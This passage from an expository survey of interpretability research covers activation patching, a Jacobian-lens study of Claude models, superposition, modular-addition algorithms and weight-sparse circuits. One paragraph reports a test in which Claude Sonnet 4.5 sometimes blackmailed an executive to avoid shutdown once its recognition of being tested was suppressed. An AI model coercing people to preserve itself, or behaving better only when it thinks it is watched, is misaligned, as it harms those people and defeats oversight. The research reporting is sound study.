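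Suppose the first of two coordinates in a layer is 1 for French text and −1 for English text, but no later layer uses it. The network handles the language somewhere else. The second coordinate is 0 for all ordinary text, but later layers would respond if it changed. French text then gives (1, 0) and English text gives (−1, 0).

If we now copy only the component along the diagonal (1, 1) from the French vector to the English one, the English vector becomes (0, 1). The output changes because the second coordinate has changed. This makes the diagonal look like the network's language feature, even though neither coordinate is one. The patch uses the difference in the first coordinate, which the network ignores, to activate the second, which ordinary text does not activate.

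This patching illusion is easy to miss if one looks only at the final output. One warning sign here is that patching part of the space has more effect than patching all of it, since replacing both coordinates gives (1, 0) and has no effect. Another is that (0, 1) lies far from any activation vector that ordinary text produces.

A successful intervention therefore shows that the network can respond to a change. Showing that the network relies on the same variable in normal operation also requires evidence that the variable normally changes in that way and that its usual effects pass through it. Ablation results can be misleading too. Removing a direction may have no effect because another part of the network takes over, or it may do a lot of damage only because later layers can't handle the altered vector.

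Better experiments compare the intervention with random changes of the same size, predict a specific new answer rather than just any change, and test whether blocking the proposed route removes the effect. Even these results may not show which algorithm the network uses. For example, editing a model's circular representation of the weekdays changed its answers, but Llama-3.1-8B appears to do the weekday calculation with ordinary addition.

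### Features that a model could put into words

Researchers can also study how later layers use a direction before asking what it represents. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic researchers in July 2026, does this for concepts that a model could mention. It looks for directions that, on average, make the model more likely to produce a given word now or later in the text.

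#### Finding the directions

For each layer, the researchers calculated how a tiny change to the residual stream at one position would affect the final layer at that position and all later ones. They averaged these effects over positions and over a thousand prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t, for t′ ≥ t

Here h_t is the activation vector at position *t*, and *J* is a matrix. Multiplying a vector by *J* and then by the model's output matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It also assigns each token a direction in every layer.

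The averaging is meant to separate a general readiness to say a word from effects specific to one prompt. There are more tokens than dimensions, so combinations of all the directions could describe almost any vector. The researchers therefore define the J-space as the set of vectors formed by adding positive amounts of only a few directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space part of the activations accounted for at most 10% of their variance beyond what random directions could explain.

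The lens often shows concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in its middle layers. The researchers swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the activation vector, leaving the rest unchanged, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden step like this, swaps produced the predicted new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

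#### Is this part of the vector special?

To test whether other directions might have worked equally well, the researchers obtained concept vectors without the lens, by averaging activations over suitable prompts. They split each vector into a J-space part and a remainder, then swapped each part separately. In one task, the model named something it had been thinking of, such as a sport. In the other, it answered questions that required an unstated intermediate step.

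| What the researchers swapped | Naming a thought | Answering with a hidden step |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the relevant J-space values held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The naming task counted a swap as successful if the new item was among the model's five most likely outputs, while the questions required the new answer to be the most likely output. The J-space part contained only about 6–7% of the variance of the vectors in the naming task and 10–15% in the questions. The bottom row suggests that the remainder had worked mainly by causing later layers to write the concept back into the J-space.

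The method selects directions for their effect on what the model says, which partly guarantees a result on naming. The hidden steps are a more demanding test, but even there, the vector for France might contain some of the vector for Paris, so swapping the country would also swap its capital. The researchers therefore compared swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer. The concept swaps took effect about 17% earlier in the network, which suggests the model used the concept to work out the answer.

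The same direction could also serve several purposes. Replacing France with China changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent, as one would expect if different later computations used one shared variable. But in 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 swaps ranked the correct new answer first. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised this to 101. Most failures involved concepts, especially numbers, that were only weakly present in the J-space before the swap.

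#### The same information inside and outside

Some tasks didn't depend on the J-space even when it contained the relevant information. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

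When the model only had to continue wrapped text, it broke lines at about the right place, but no character counts appeared in the J-space. When it had to state the length of a line, the counts appeared. Replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties changed the stated length but not the line breaks. So the model can use character counts in two ways, and a lens that detects only words would miss their use in ordinary line breaking. The earlier study of Claude 3.5 Haiku found a curved representation used for line breaking.

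Removing the ten most active J-lens directions at each position, over a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy on questions with a hidden step almost to zero. Accuracy on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions barely fell. On mathematical word problems, accuracy fell less when the model could write out its working, presumably because it then had less to keep in its activations.

#### Objections

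The researchers compare the J-space to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists propose for the brain, a limited store of information that many separate processes can use. They take no position on whether language models have experiences. Anthropic invited outside comments, which appear in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026).

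In that collection, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues accept that some representations are privileged but doubt that the experiments establish a single workspace. Many independent mechanisms might make the representations available and let them influence later computations. MLP layers amplified J-lens directions up to about ten times as much as random ones, and some attention heads were especially good at copying them. But a method that selects directions for their influence on future words should find influential ones. No heads were as good at copying a rotated set of the J-lens directions, which kept the same angles between them. Geometry alone therefore can't explain the copying, but different heads might still copy different fragments.

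The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache wanted evidence that concepts enter the workspace abruptly, as they believe happens in the brain. The researchers then mixed the embeddings of two countries in varying proportions. Activations in early layers changed smoothly with the mixture, but from about 38% of the way through the network they settled on one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache think this supports the comparison with the brain, but note that the brain's workspace sustains its contents through feedback loops, which a single pass through a transformer lacks.

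Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, is convinced that models have a kind of working memory. He thinks the J-space only roughly approximates it, because many concepts don't correspond to a single token. His team tried to reproduce the results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. In his commentary, Nanda reports success with multilingual prompts, partial success with instructions to hold a concept in mind, and failure on poetry and arithmetic. In questions with a hidden step, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so those results don't show that Qwen used the concept as a step. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy, and that experimental mistakes or the weaker model could explain the other failures.

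He also questions an experiment on a test scenario in which Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 normal runs, but it did in 13 of 180 runs when the researchers removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional". They conclude that recognising the test had helped to restrain the model. But the removal also cut the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested from 71% to 3%. Since what a model writes affects what it does next, the intervention may have worked partly by suppressing those statements.

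Nanda's team made one discovery of its own, that the lens often showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" on ambiguous sentences. Like the loop counter, these tokens seem to describe something the model is doing rather than a property of the text. Steering against them made Qwen less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. But removing them had little effect, so they may be a by-product of the process that resolves the ambiguity.

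## How data and training decide which features form

A transformer with random weights already contains some readable structure, as the tests of autoencoders on untrained Pythia models showed. Some networks learn a task well while their features barely change during training. In others, the features depend on how much data there is, which concepts occur together, and what the network learns first.

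Much of the evidence comes from small networks, where researchers can change only one aspect of training and see how the features change. In large models, they can usually only observe that a representation matches some pattern in the data, which doesn't show what caused the match.

### Lazy and rich training

Theorists call training *lazy* if the network stays close to its linear approximation at initialisation. For weights *w* that start at w₀, this approximation is

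f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀) · (w − w₀)

The gradient ∇f(x; w₀) lists how strongly each weight affects the output for the input *x*. In the linear approximation, this gradient never changes, so training can only recombine features already present at the random starting weights. In *rich* training, the weights move far enough to change the gradients, and the hidden layers develop new features.

One can move a network between the two regimes by multiplying its output by a constant. Take a network with two weights, *u* and *v*, which both start at 1, and the output

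α(uv − 1)x

Suppose the network has to learn to output *x* itself, which requires α(uv − 1) = 1. If α = 1, the product uv has to reach 2, and gradient descent takes each weight to about 1.41. If α = 100, uv only has to reach 1.01, and each weight stops at about 1.005. The network fits the data perfectly in both cases, but the gradient of its output with respect to *u*, which is αvx, grows by 41% when α = 1 and by only 0.5% when α = 100.

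Larger lazy networks can also perform well. This is less surprising given that a wide enough random layer already makes every pairwise AND of its inputs readable. But a catalogue of a lazy network's hidden features would mostly describe its random starting weights, since what it learned would be spread across many tiny weight changes.

### Differences among rich networks

"Rich" only means that the features changed, not that they improved or that they changed in any particular way. Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, looked for differences within the rich regime. They treated all the activation vectors for one class of input, such as cats, as a cloud of points and measured how easily a flat boundary could separate the clouds. Their measure, capacity, is roughly the number of classes divided by the number of dimensions needed to keep them separable.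 It is approximately

(1 + 1/R²) / D

where *R* is the radius of the clouds relative to their centres' distance from the origin, and *D* is the effective number of dimensions in which they vary. With R = 1 and D = 10, the capacity is 0.2. Halving the radius raises it to 0.5, and halving the dimension raises it to 0.4.

Chou and colleagues trained two-layer networks on artificial data and varied the scale of the output (α above). As training went from lazy to moderately rich, both the radius and the dimension shrank. In still richer training, the radius grew again while the dimension fell further. Networks that could already separate the classes fairly well at the start mainly reduced the radius.

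Networks can also reach the same capacity with different geometry. In recurrent networks trained on simple decision tasks, low-rank starting weights led to clouds with a larger radius and a lower dimension than high-rank ones did.

Very rich training can make features too specialised. Researchers trained image classifiers on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, then trained a linear classifier on the last layer's activations to recognise the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. As training became richer, accuracy on the new classes rose and then fell sharply, while accuracy on the original ten kept improving.

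Because the researchers set the scale themselves, the experiment shows that richer training caused the drop. The evidence for their geometric explanation is only correlational, and the explanation differs between architectures. The drop came with a larger radius in VGG-11 and with a higher dimension in ResNet-18. Capacity also measures only how well the features separate the classes, so it can't identify the features.

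### Storing examples or storing features

The original toy model of superposition was trained on an unlimited supply of fresh data. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues trained the same model on fixed sets of examples of different sizes. The data had 10,000 features, each active in one example in a thousand, so a typical example had about ten active features. The model had to compress each example into two dimensions and then reconstruct it.

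On small datasets, the feature directions were scattered with no clear pattern, but the activation vectors for the training examples formed a regular polygon with one corner per example. The network had stored the training examples instead of the features. Examples are well suited to superposition because no two occur at once, so they cannot interfere.

On large datasets, the network stored five of the features as a pentagon and largely did not represent the other 9,995. On datasets of intermediate size, neither description fit well, and the loss on new data rose before it fell as the dataset grew, a pattern called double descent.

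Two outside researchers replicated the main results. Adam Jermyn found the same three patterns, but his networks began to store features at 20,000 examples instead of 5,000. Neither he nor the original team could explain the difference. Marius Hobbhahn saw double descent with a tenth as many features and less sparse inputs.

Jermyn then found that changing the frequency of the features changed the threshold, but changing the strength of weight decay did not. Networks learned features once each one appeared about ten times in the dataset, which takes about 10,000 examples at a frequency of one in a thousand. This rule was less exact for networks with more hidden dimensions. When Jermyn repeated one example five times in a dataset of 30,000, the network learned a direction for it alongside those for four features, but no longer had one for the fifth feature.

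In this toy model, the amount of data and how often examples repeat determine what the network stores. Henighan and colleagues call their account of memorisation naive and leave open whether it applies to real models. If it does, a dictionary for a language model might contain both directions for general properties and directions for particular passages that appeared many times in the training text.

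### When interference helps

The toy model's features were independent, unlike words such as "December" and "Christmas", which often appear together. Prieto and colleagues studied the effect of such correlations by training the toy model's autoencoder on Wikipedia text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a stretch of text, so they knew the features exactly and the correlations were real.

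Overlap between correlated features can be useful. Suppose two words always appear together, and a network stores both in one dimension with a weight of 0.71 each. When they appear, *h* is 1.41, and each word gets the correct reading of 0.71 × 1.41 = 1. Half of that reading comes from the word itself and half from interference by the other word. If the words occurred independently, the same weights would give both words a reading of 0.5 whenever only one appeared, so the readings wouldn't show which word was present.

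Weight decay also favours the shared code, because it penalises the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 1 for the shared code's two weights and 2 for two separate directions of length 1. More generally, a code that filters out interference with a ReLU needs a sum of about 1 per feature, while a code that relies on correlations needs only about 1 per dimension.

To test this, Prieto and colleagues varied the number of dimensions and the weight decay. With twelve artificial features correlated in a cycle, networks with fewer than six dimensions arranged the features in a circle. Networks with six to ten dimensions arranged them in antipodal pairs and relied on the ReLU, and a network with twelve dimensions gave each feature a perpendicular direction. On the Wikipedia data, related words clustered together in a network with 200 dimensions. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but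 returned when the researchers added weight decay.

The two strategies can coexist in one network, or even for one word. A network reconstructed "Beatles" very poorly when the word was the only input, but surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the validation samples that contained it, so the network reconstructs "Beatles" partly from context. In the network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words reasonably well (an R² of at least 0.5), while another 4,073 required a nonlinear decoder.

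The months formed a circle in these networks too, and applying principal component analysis directly to the word data produced the same circle. But circles can also form without any correlations. In modular addition, each pair of numbers occurs only once, so no two numbers occur together more often than any other two, and networks still arrange the numbers in circles.

In a similar case, Prieto and colleagues trained a network to tell in which direction one American city lies from another, given only an arbitrary symbol for each city. The task required a map, so the network learned the cities' coordinates. A linear probe trained on some of the cities could locate the others with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only the coordinate directions in the embeddings reduced the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing those directions reduced it to 22%.

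### Curves from word statistics

For months and years, a mathematical account can predict the shape of the curve. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start with simple word embeddings such as word2vec, which learn only from how often pairs of words appear near each other. They score each pair by

M = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

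where Pᵢⱼ is how often words *i* and *j* occur together and PᵢPⱼ is how often they would do so by chance. The score is zero at chance and positive above it. If the embeddings have enough dimensions, the dot product of two words' vectors is approximately their score.

The important assumption is that the score for two months depends only on the time between them, so January and March have the same score as June and August. Suppose the four seasons have the same symmetry. Each season word occurs near itself three times as often as chance (a score of 1), near the neighbouring seasons as often as chance (0), and near the opposite season a third as often as chance (−1). The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) have these dot products, so co-occurrence statistics alone place the seasons on a circle.

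For the months, the score falls off roughly exponentially with the time between them, and two dimensions are no longer enough. Karkada and colleagues prove that the coordinates then come in pairs,

aₙ cos(πnx) and aₙ sin(πnx)

where *x* is the time of year, scaled to run from −1 to 1, and *n* is the number of cycles per year. The amplitude aₙ shrinks as *n* grows, so a plot of the two strongest components shows a plain circle, and the faster waves add ripples. Years of history don't repeat, so they form an open curve with similar ripples. The slow waves are enough for a linear probe to estimate a year fairly well, and each faster wave makes the estimate more precise.

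These predictions matched embeddings trained on Wikipedia. Karkada and colleagues then tried to break the pattern by deleting every month-to-month entry from a table of scores for 25,000 words. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in a circle in the right order (excluding "May", which has other meanings). The information remained in the months' scores with other words, such as "ski", which appears more often with "December" than with "August". A handful of such seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

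For word embeddings, the evidence includes a proof and an experiment that changed the statistics. For large language models, Karkada and colleagues show that the shapes match, but they did not retrain a model on altered text. Steering experiments by Bhalla and colleagues show that moving Llama's activations along such curves changes its outputs, but they do not show that word statistics produced the curves. Language models also change the shapes as they process a prompt. When the context made clear that "May" meant the month, the arrangement of the months became more circular from layer to layer, which a theory based on word pairs does not explain.

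### Simple, common and early features

Training also affects how strongly a network represents each feature. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to compute two features of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The two features were independent, each had its own output, and the networks learned to compute both perfectly on new inputs.

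Even so, the easy fact accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. A plot of the top two principal components showed two clusters, one for each value of the easy fact, and almost no trace of the hard one. The easy fact's share of the variance kept growing after the network had learned it, especially while the network was learning the hard fact.

The researchers then changed the conditions one at a time:

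- *Order.* Training on the hard fact first narrowed the gap but did not close it.
- *Intermediate steps.* A network can compute the hard fact in many ways, and the activations may represent combinations of the four entries instead of the answer. When the researchers counted every such combination and also trained on the hard fact first, the gap disappeared.
- *Frequency.* Features present in 10% of the inputs took up less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%.

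Transformers also represented features more strongly when those features had to come earlier in the output. These results are causal, but some combinations of architecture, optimiser and task weakened or reversed the biases.

This is a problem for methods based on variance. Suppose an easy feature moves the activations by 3 in either direction and a hard one moves them by 0.5. The variances are 9 and 0.25, so an autoencoder that left out the hard feature would still account for 97% of the total variance, even if half of the network's outputs depended on that feature.

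The order of learning also matters for language models because developers usually train them further after pretraining, by fine-tuning them on selected examples or rewarding good outputs. A behaviour learned at this late stage could strongly affect what the model does while accounting for little of the variance in its activations. Two models with the same behaviour could also represent it differently because they learned it at different stages. Lampinen and colleagues demonstrated both effects only in much simpler settings, so both remain possibilities to check in language models.

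Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) found a similar order of learning in a full-sized image classifier. In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, they extracted 10,000 features from a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They rated a feature as complex if linear probes could read it only in late layers. Simple features, such as sky and watermarks, dominated early in training, and complex ones, such as whiskers and insect legs, emerged gradually. The features that mattered most to the classifier's decisions tended to be simple, and they became readable in earlier layers as training continued.

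This study observed only one network, so it can't separate the effect of complexity from that of other differences. For example, sky is presumably also more common in photographs than whiskers.

### Two algorithms for one task

Changing a network's architecture can change the algorithm it learns, even on identical data. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues analyzed added numbers by rotating around a circle. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on addition modulo 59 and found that many learned a different algorithm.

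The alternative is easiest to see on an ordinary clock face, with 12 at the top and 30° between hours. The network takes the midpoint between the two numbers it has to add. All the pairs in this table add up to 8 o'clock:

| Numbers | Angle of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | 120° | 0.87 |
| 2 and 6 | 120° | 0.5 |
| 9 and 11 | 300° | 0.87 |
| 1 and 7 | None | 0 |

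Apart from the pair in the bottom row, the midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Doubling either angle gives 240°, the position of 8. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is closest to, as if the clock were a pizza cut into slices. The Clock algorithm has to multiply its inputs, but this Pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can compute easily. The network can double an angle, for instance, by using the approximation

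cos 2t ≈ |cos t| − |sin t|

The weakness is pairs on opposite sides of the clock. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, but so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, which add up to 10. Pairs that are nearly opposite give short midpoints and therefore weak answers. For a possible answer *c*, the two algorithms produce the scores

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

In one network with its attention fixed to treat both numbers equally, Zhong and colleagues isolated each circle and compared the formulas. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the scores, and the Clock formula explained 75%. The network had several circles with different spacings, which compensated for the weak pairs because numbers opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. Accuracy was 33% with one circle and 91% with three.

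To find out what determines which algorithm a network uses, the researchers gradually replaced this fixed attention with ordinary learned attention. Networks with little learned attention mostly used Pizza, and those with a lot of it mostly used Clock, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. In wider networks, the boundary came at a higher level of learned attention. All the networks in this comparison had circular embeddings and reached perfect accuracy on new pairs, so neither property could be used to tell which algorithm a network had learned.

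Many networks used neither algorithm, so the clean circuit for modular addition is one of several outcomes, even on this simple task. Among the transformers that solved the task, only 34% of those with one layer had circular embeddings, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or twisted curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms these networks used for later work.

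### Fractured representations

Clock and Pizza are both tidy once understood. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that training towards a fixed objective, usually by gradient descent, tends to produce much messier representations, which are both fractured and entangled. A representation is *fractured* if the network handles one regularity with several disconnected mechanisms, and *entangled* if mechanisms that should be independent affect one another. They also suspect that good performance can hide these faults.

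#### The two skulls

Their main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A small network drew each picture by computing each pixel's colour from its coordinates. Users chose the pictures they liked, and an evolutionary algorithm produced variations by changing the network's weights and occasionally adding neurons. There was no target picture, but one line of descent eventually led to a picture of a skull.

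Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network in ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then trained the same architecture from random weights by gradient descent to draw the same skull, and the two pictures looked identical.

The networks' only inputs are positions in the picture, so any neuron's activity can also be drawn as a picture. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appeared only at the output, after layers of irregular patches. Changing single weights of the evolved network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while such changes in the trained network only distorted the picture.

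Two other Picbreeder images gave similar results, and so did training with ReLU neurons. The difference also remained when the researchers changed the weights in random directions, so they think the trained network is unlikely to have the same tidy structure in rotated form.

#### What could explain the difference

The comparison shows that networks with the same output can differ greatly inside, but it doesn't isolate the cause. The evolved network had no fixed target, grew gradually and depended on human taste. Its ancestors were symmetric long before they looked like skulls. Kumar and colleagues cite an older experiment in which Woolley and Stanley ran the same kind of evolution with Picbreeder images as fixed targets. The resulting networks were larger than the originals, which suggests that the fixed target may matter more than gradient descent.

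The test also favours the evolved network. The target was a picture that a compact network had already drawn and that users had kept because they liked it. The trained network had to reproduce only a single picture and was given the correct colour for every pixel, so learning the symmetry would have helped it little.

There is less evidence about large models. In three attempts at each task, GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace chosen numbers in a list but failed at the same task with words. A fractured representation could cause such errors, but so could other faults. A later model's success also does not show whether the fracture has gone.

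Looking inside networks gives better evidence. Kumar and colleagues cite work on a transformer trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. The transformer tracked the board with many local rules for particular squares instead of one general rule.

But ordinary training doesn't always lead to this. The transformers that Shai and colleagues trained on five hidden processes represented each process in its own subspace, and the modular-addition network replaced memorised answers with a general circuit. In both cases the same regularity applied to many examples, so learning it once helped with all of them.

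*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025), a theoretical paper, restates the hypothesis in causal terms, describing fracture as a case where two representations agree on ordinary data but differ under intervention. This explains why benchmarks could miss fracture, but the paper adds no experimental test. Kumar and colleagues propose a more direct test: training a single network to draw two different skulls, then four, eight and many more. At some point, learning once that skulls are symmetric might become easier for the network than learning both sides of every skull separately.

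## Architecture and training choices that make features easier to read

Researchers can try to make a network easier to read by changing its architecture or training, since ordinary training may leave it messier than necessary. One aim is to align features with single neurons or coordinates, so that they know where to look.

### What makes an axis special

The residual stream, as described earlier, has no privileged basis. To see why, suppose we multiply every vector *x* in it by a rotation matrix R. A layer that reads the stream by computing Wx gives the same result as before if we replace W with WRᵀ, since

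(WRᵀ)(Rx) = Wx

Each layer that writes to the stream must now write a rotated output, so we multiply its output matrix by R. RMSNorm, the usual normalisation step, works as before because it divides a vector by a number that depends only on the vector's length, which a rotation doesn't change. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, adds that R has to be the same for the embeddings, every layer and the output matrix, because they all share one stream. Many models also multiply each coordinate by its own learned gain after normalising. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) lists these gains among the parts that cannot absorb a rotation, though we can first merge them into the next weight matrix.

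Inside an MLP, the axes do matter, because rotating a layer's neurons changes what the layer computes. For example, a ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if we first rotate (1, −1) by 45°, it becomes (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again.

The optimiser can make axes special too. Developers commonly train language models with Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by a running average of that gradient's recent size. On the first step, this leaves only the signs, so a gradient of (3, 1) gives a step along (1, 1), ignoring the overall minus sign. In coordinates rotated by 45°, the same gradient is (2.83, −1.41) and Adam steps along (1, −1), which is (1.41, 0) in the original coordinates. Plain gradient descent would step along (3, 1) in both cases.

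*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) reports the size of this effect on the small problem of recovering a matrix from measurements. Rotating the coordinates made no difference to gradient descent beyond rounding error, but it changed the matrix that Adam found by about a third of its size. On average, Adam recovered the true matrix about equally well with and without the rotation. The random starting weights have no preferred direction, so no set of axes could have been best on average.

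In transformers, the usual coordinates seem to suit Adam. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) reports that a GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters did significantly worse when its parameters were rotated during training. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) also found that rotation harms transformers, especially in the weights that produce attention values, but hardly affects a ResNet-50. These results concern how well training works and don't show that any axis has a meaning.

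### Partially canonical axes

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested the residual-stream axes of 12 language models from six families. Most were transformers, but three were Mamba models, which use a different architecture without attention.

They gave two models the same 627 sentences. Using some of the sentences, they matched each coordinate of one model to the single coordinate of the other that correlated with it most strongly, then measured the correlation on the rest. They repeated this after a random rotation, which preserves all distances between activation vectors. If the axes were arbitrary, the rotation should make no difference. They also matched the coordinates to brain scans from two experiments in which people read the same sentences.

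| Compared with | Original axes | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Other language models | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Brain responses, 384 sentences | 0.065 | 0.054 |
| Brain responses, 243 sentences | 0.071 | 0.052 |

The differences are small but consistent. The original axes did better in all 12 pairs of models, and for all 12 models in both brain experiments. They also matched linguistic properties better, by 0.018 (for grammatical correctness) to 0.054 (for ratings of how strongly people perceive a word's meaning through each sense).

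However, when the researchers searched for the best rotation, a single one fitted to all the linguistic tasks at once gave correlations of 0.58 to 0.78 on new examples, far above the original axes. They therefore call the original axes "partially canonical". A coordinate that beats a random direction can still respond to many unrelated things.

Most of the preference for the original axes developed during training. Between Pythia models with different random seeds, the advantage of these axes averaged 0.003 before training, which could be chance, and 0.014 afterwards. de Varda and colleagues suggest Adam may be a cause. If a few MLP neurons supply most of what a coordinate receives, the coordinate may respond to the same inputs as those neurons. The researchers didn't test this.

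*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion from nine Pythia-70m models trained with different seeds. The rotation that best mapped one model's residual stream onto another's looked random. A sparse autoencoder trained on one model failed on another until the researchers applied the rotation. Both findings can be true, because a preference this weak could easily go undetected in the overall statistics of a rotation. For most purposes, single coordinates of the residual stream are still a poor place to look for features.

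### Setting most of the weights to zero

Limiting a network to very few weights should strengthen its tendency to align features with single coordinates. Reading a feature that lies along one coordinate takes one weight, whereas reading a feature spread evenly over four coordinates takes four.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code so that most of their weights ended up at zero. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. A zeroed weight could return if a later update made it large enough. They started with all the weights and gradually reduced the number they kept over the first half of training, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also kept only the largest quarter of the activations in most places in the network.

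#### Isolating a circuit

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of some code. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network that could still perform it. They divided the network into *nodes*, each a single neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads or writes one residual coordinate. An *edge* is a nonzero weight connecting two nodes.

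The pruning algorithm gives each node a number and keeps the node only if the number is positive. It trains these numbers to minimise a combination of the task loss and the count of remaining nodes. Switching a node on or off is a sudden jump with no useful gradient, so the algorithm uses the gradient of a smooth curve instead. It freezes deleted nodes at their average activation over the training data. The usual target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the correct answer a probability of about 86%.

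At any given task loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from a dense model that predicted code equally well. When the researchers deleted only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

#### Closing a string

Python programmers can put text in single or double quotation marks, as long as both ends match. The circuit that chooses the closing mark has 12 nodes and nine edges, and it works in four steps:

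1. The first MLP layer computes two values for each token. A "quote detector" neuron is positive on both kinds of opening mark. A "quote type" neuron is positive on double marks and negative on single ones.
2. A later attention head uses the detector as its key. The last token always has the same positive query, so the head attends mainly to the opening mark.
3. The head copies the quote type from the opening mark to the last token.
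4. A positive value there favours a double closing mark, and a negative value favours a single one.

Suppose the attention score is 6 at the opening mark and 0 at ten other tokens. The head then gives the mark e⁶/(e⁶ + 10), or about 98%, of its attention. If the quote type is +1 or −1, the last token receives about +0.98 or −0.98.

The two neurons and the head's two channels have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, including the nine in the circuit. Gao and colleagues think someone could have traced a circuit like this without knowing the task in advance. They are less hopeful about another circuit, which determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, because its six main channels have 283 edges.

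The bracket circuit led to a successful prediction. The circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. One open bracket in ten tokens gives 0.1 and two give 0.2, but two in forty tokens give only 0.05. The model should therefore mistake long nested lists for flat ones. The unpruned model did, as did dense models of similar ability.

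#### The price

In a model of fixed total size, cutting the number of nonzero weights made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both, so the tradeoff between ability and readability depends on model size. However, sparse models took 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of the same ability, partly because graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers and can't easily skip scattered zeros.

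Gao and colleagues also struggled to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still describes this as a challenge. Larger models exist, but with much milder sparsity. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) reports on models with about 416 million parameters, trained to predict steps in mathematical proofs. The sparsest kept 10% of their weights, a hundred times the share in OpenAI's sparsest models.

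### Readable circuits that the model doesn't use

A small circuit that solves a task may not solve it the way the full model does. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), Jacob Drori examined this in two-layer models trained on simple stories. He largely reproduced the main result, finding that sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one on two tasks, but only some did on a third.

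He then gave the pruning algorithm a nonsense task. After a phrase such as "when leo went to the woods," the correct next word was "is" for male names and "when" for female names. A model of English should have no mechanism for this, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The normal task, with "he" and "she" as the correct words, needed about ten nodes. The algorithm had apparently built a new mechanism by deleting nodes selectively.

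Similar problems occurred on real tasks. In one model, an attention head attended to the earlier name to predict the pronoun. In the pruned circuit, the head instead spread its attention evenly and relied on values that were large only at names. Other nodes changed meaning, including one that was active on male names in the original model and on female names in the pruned one.

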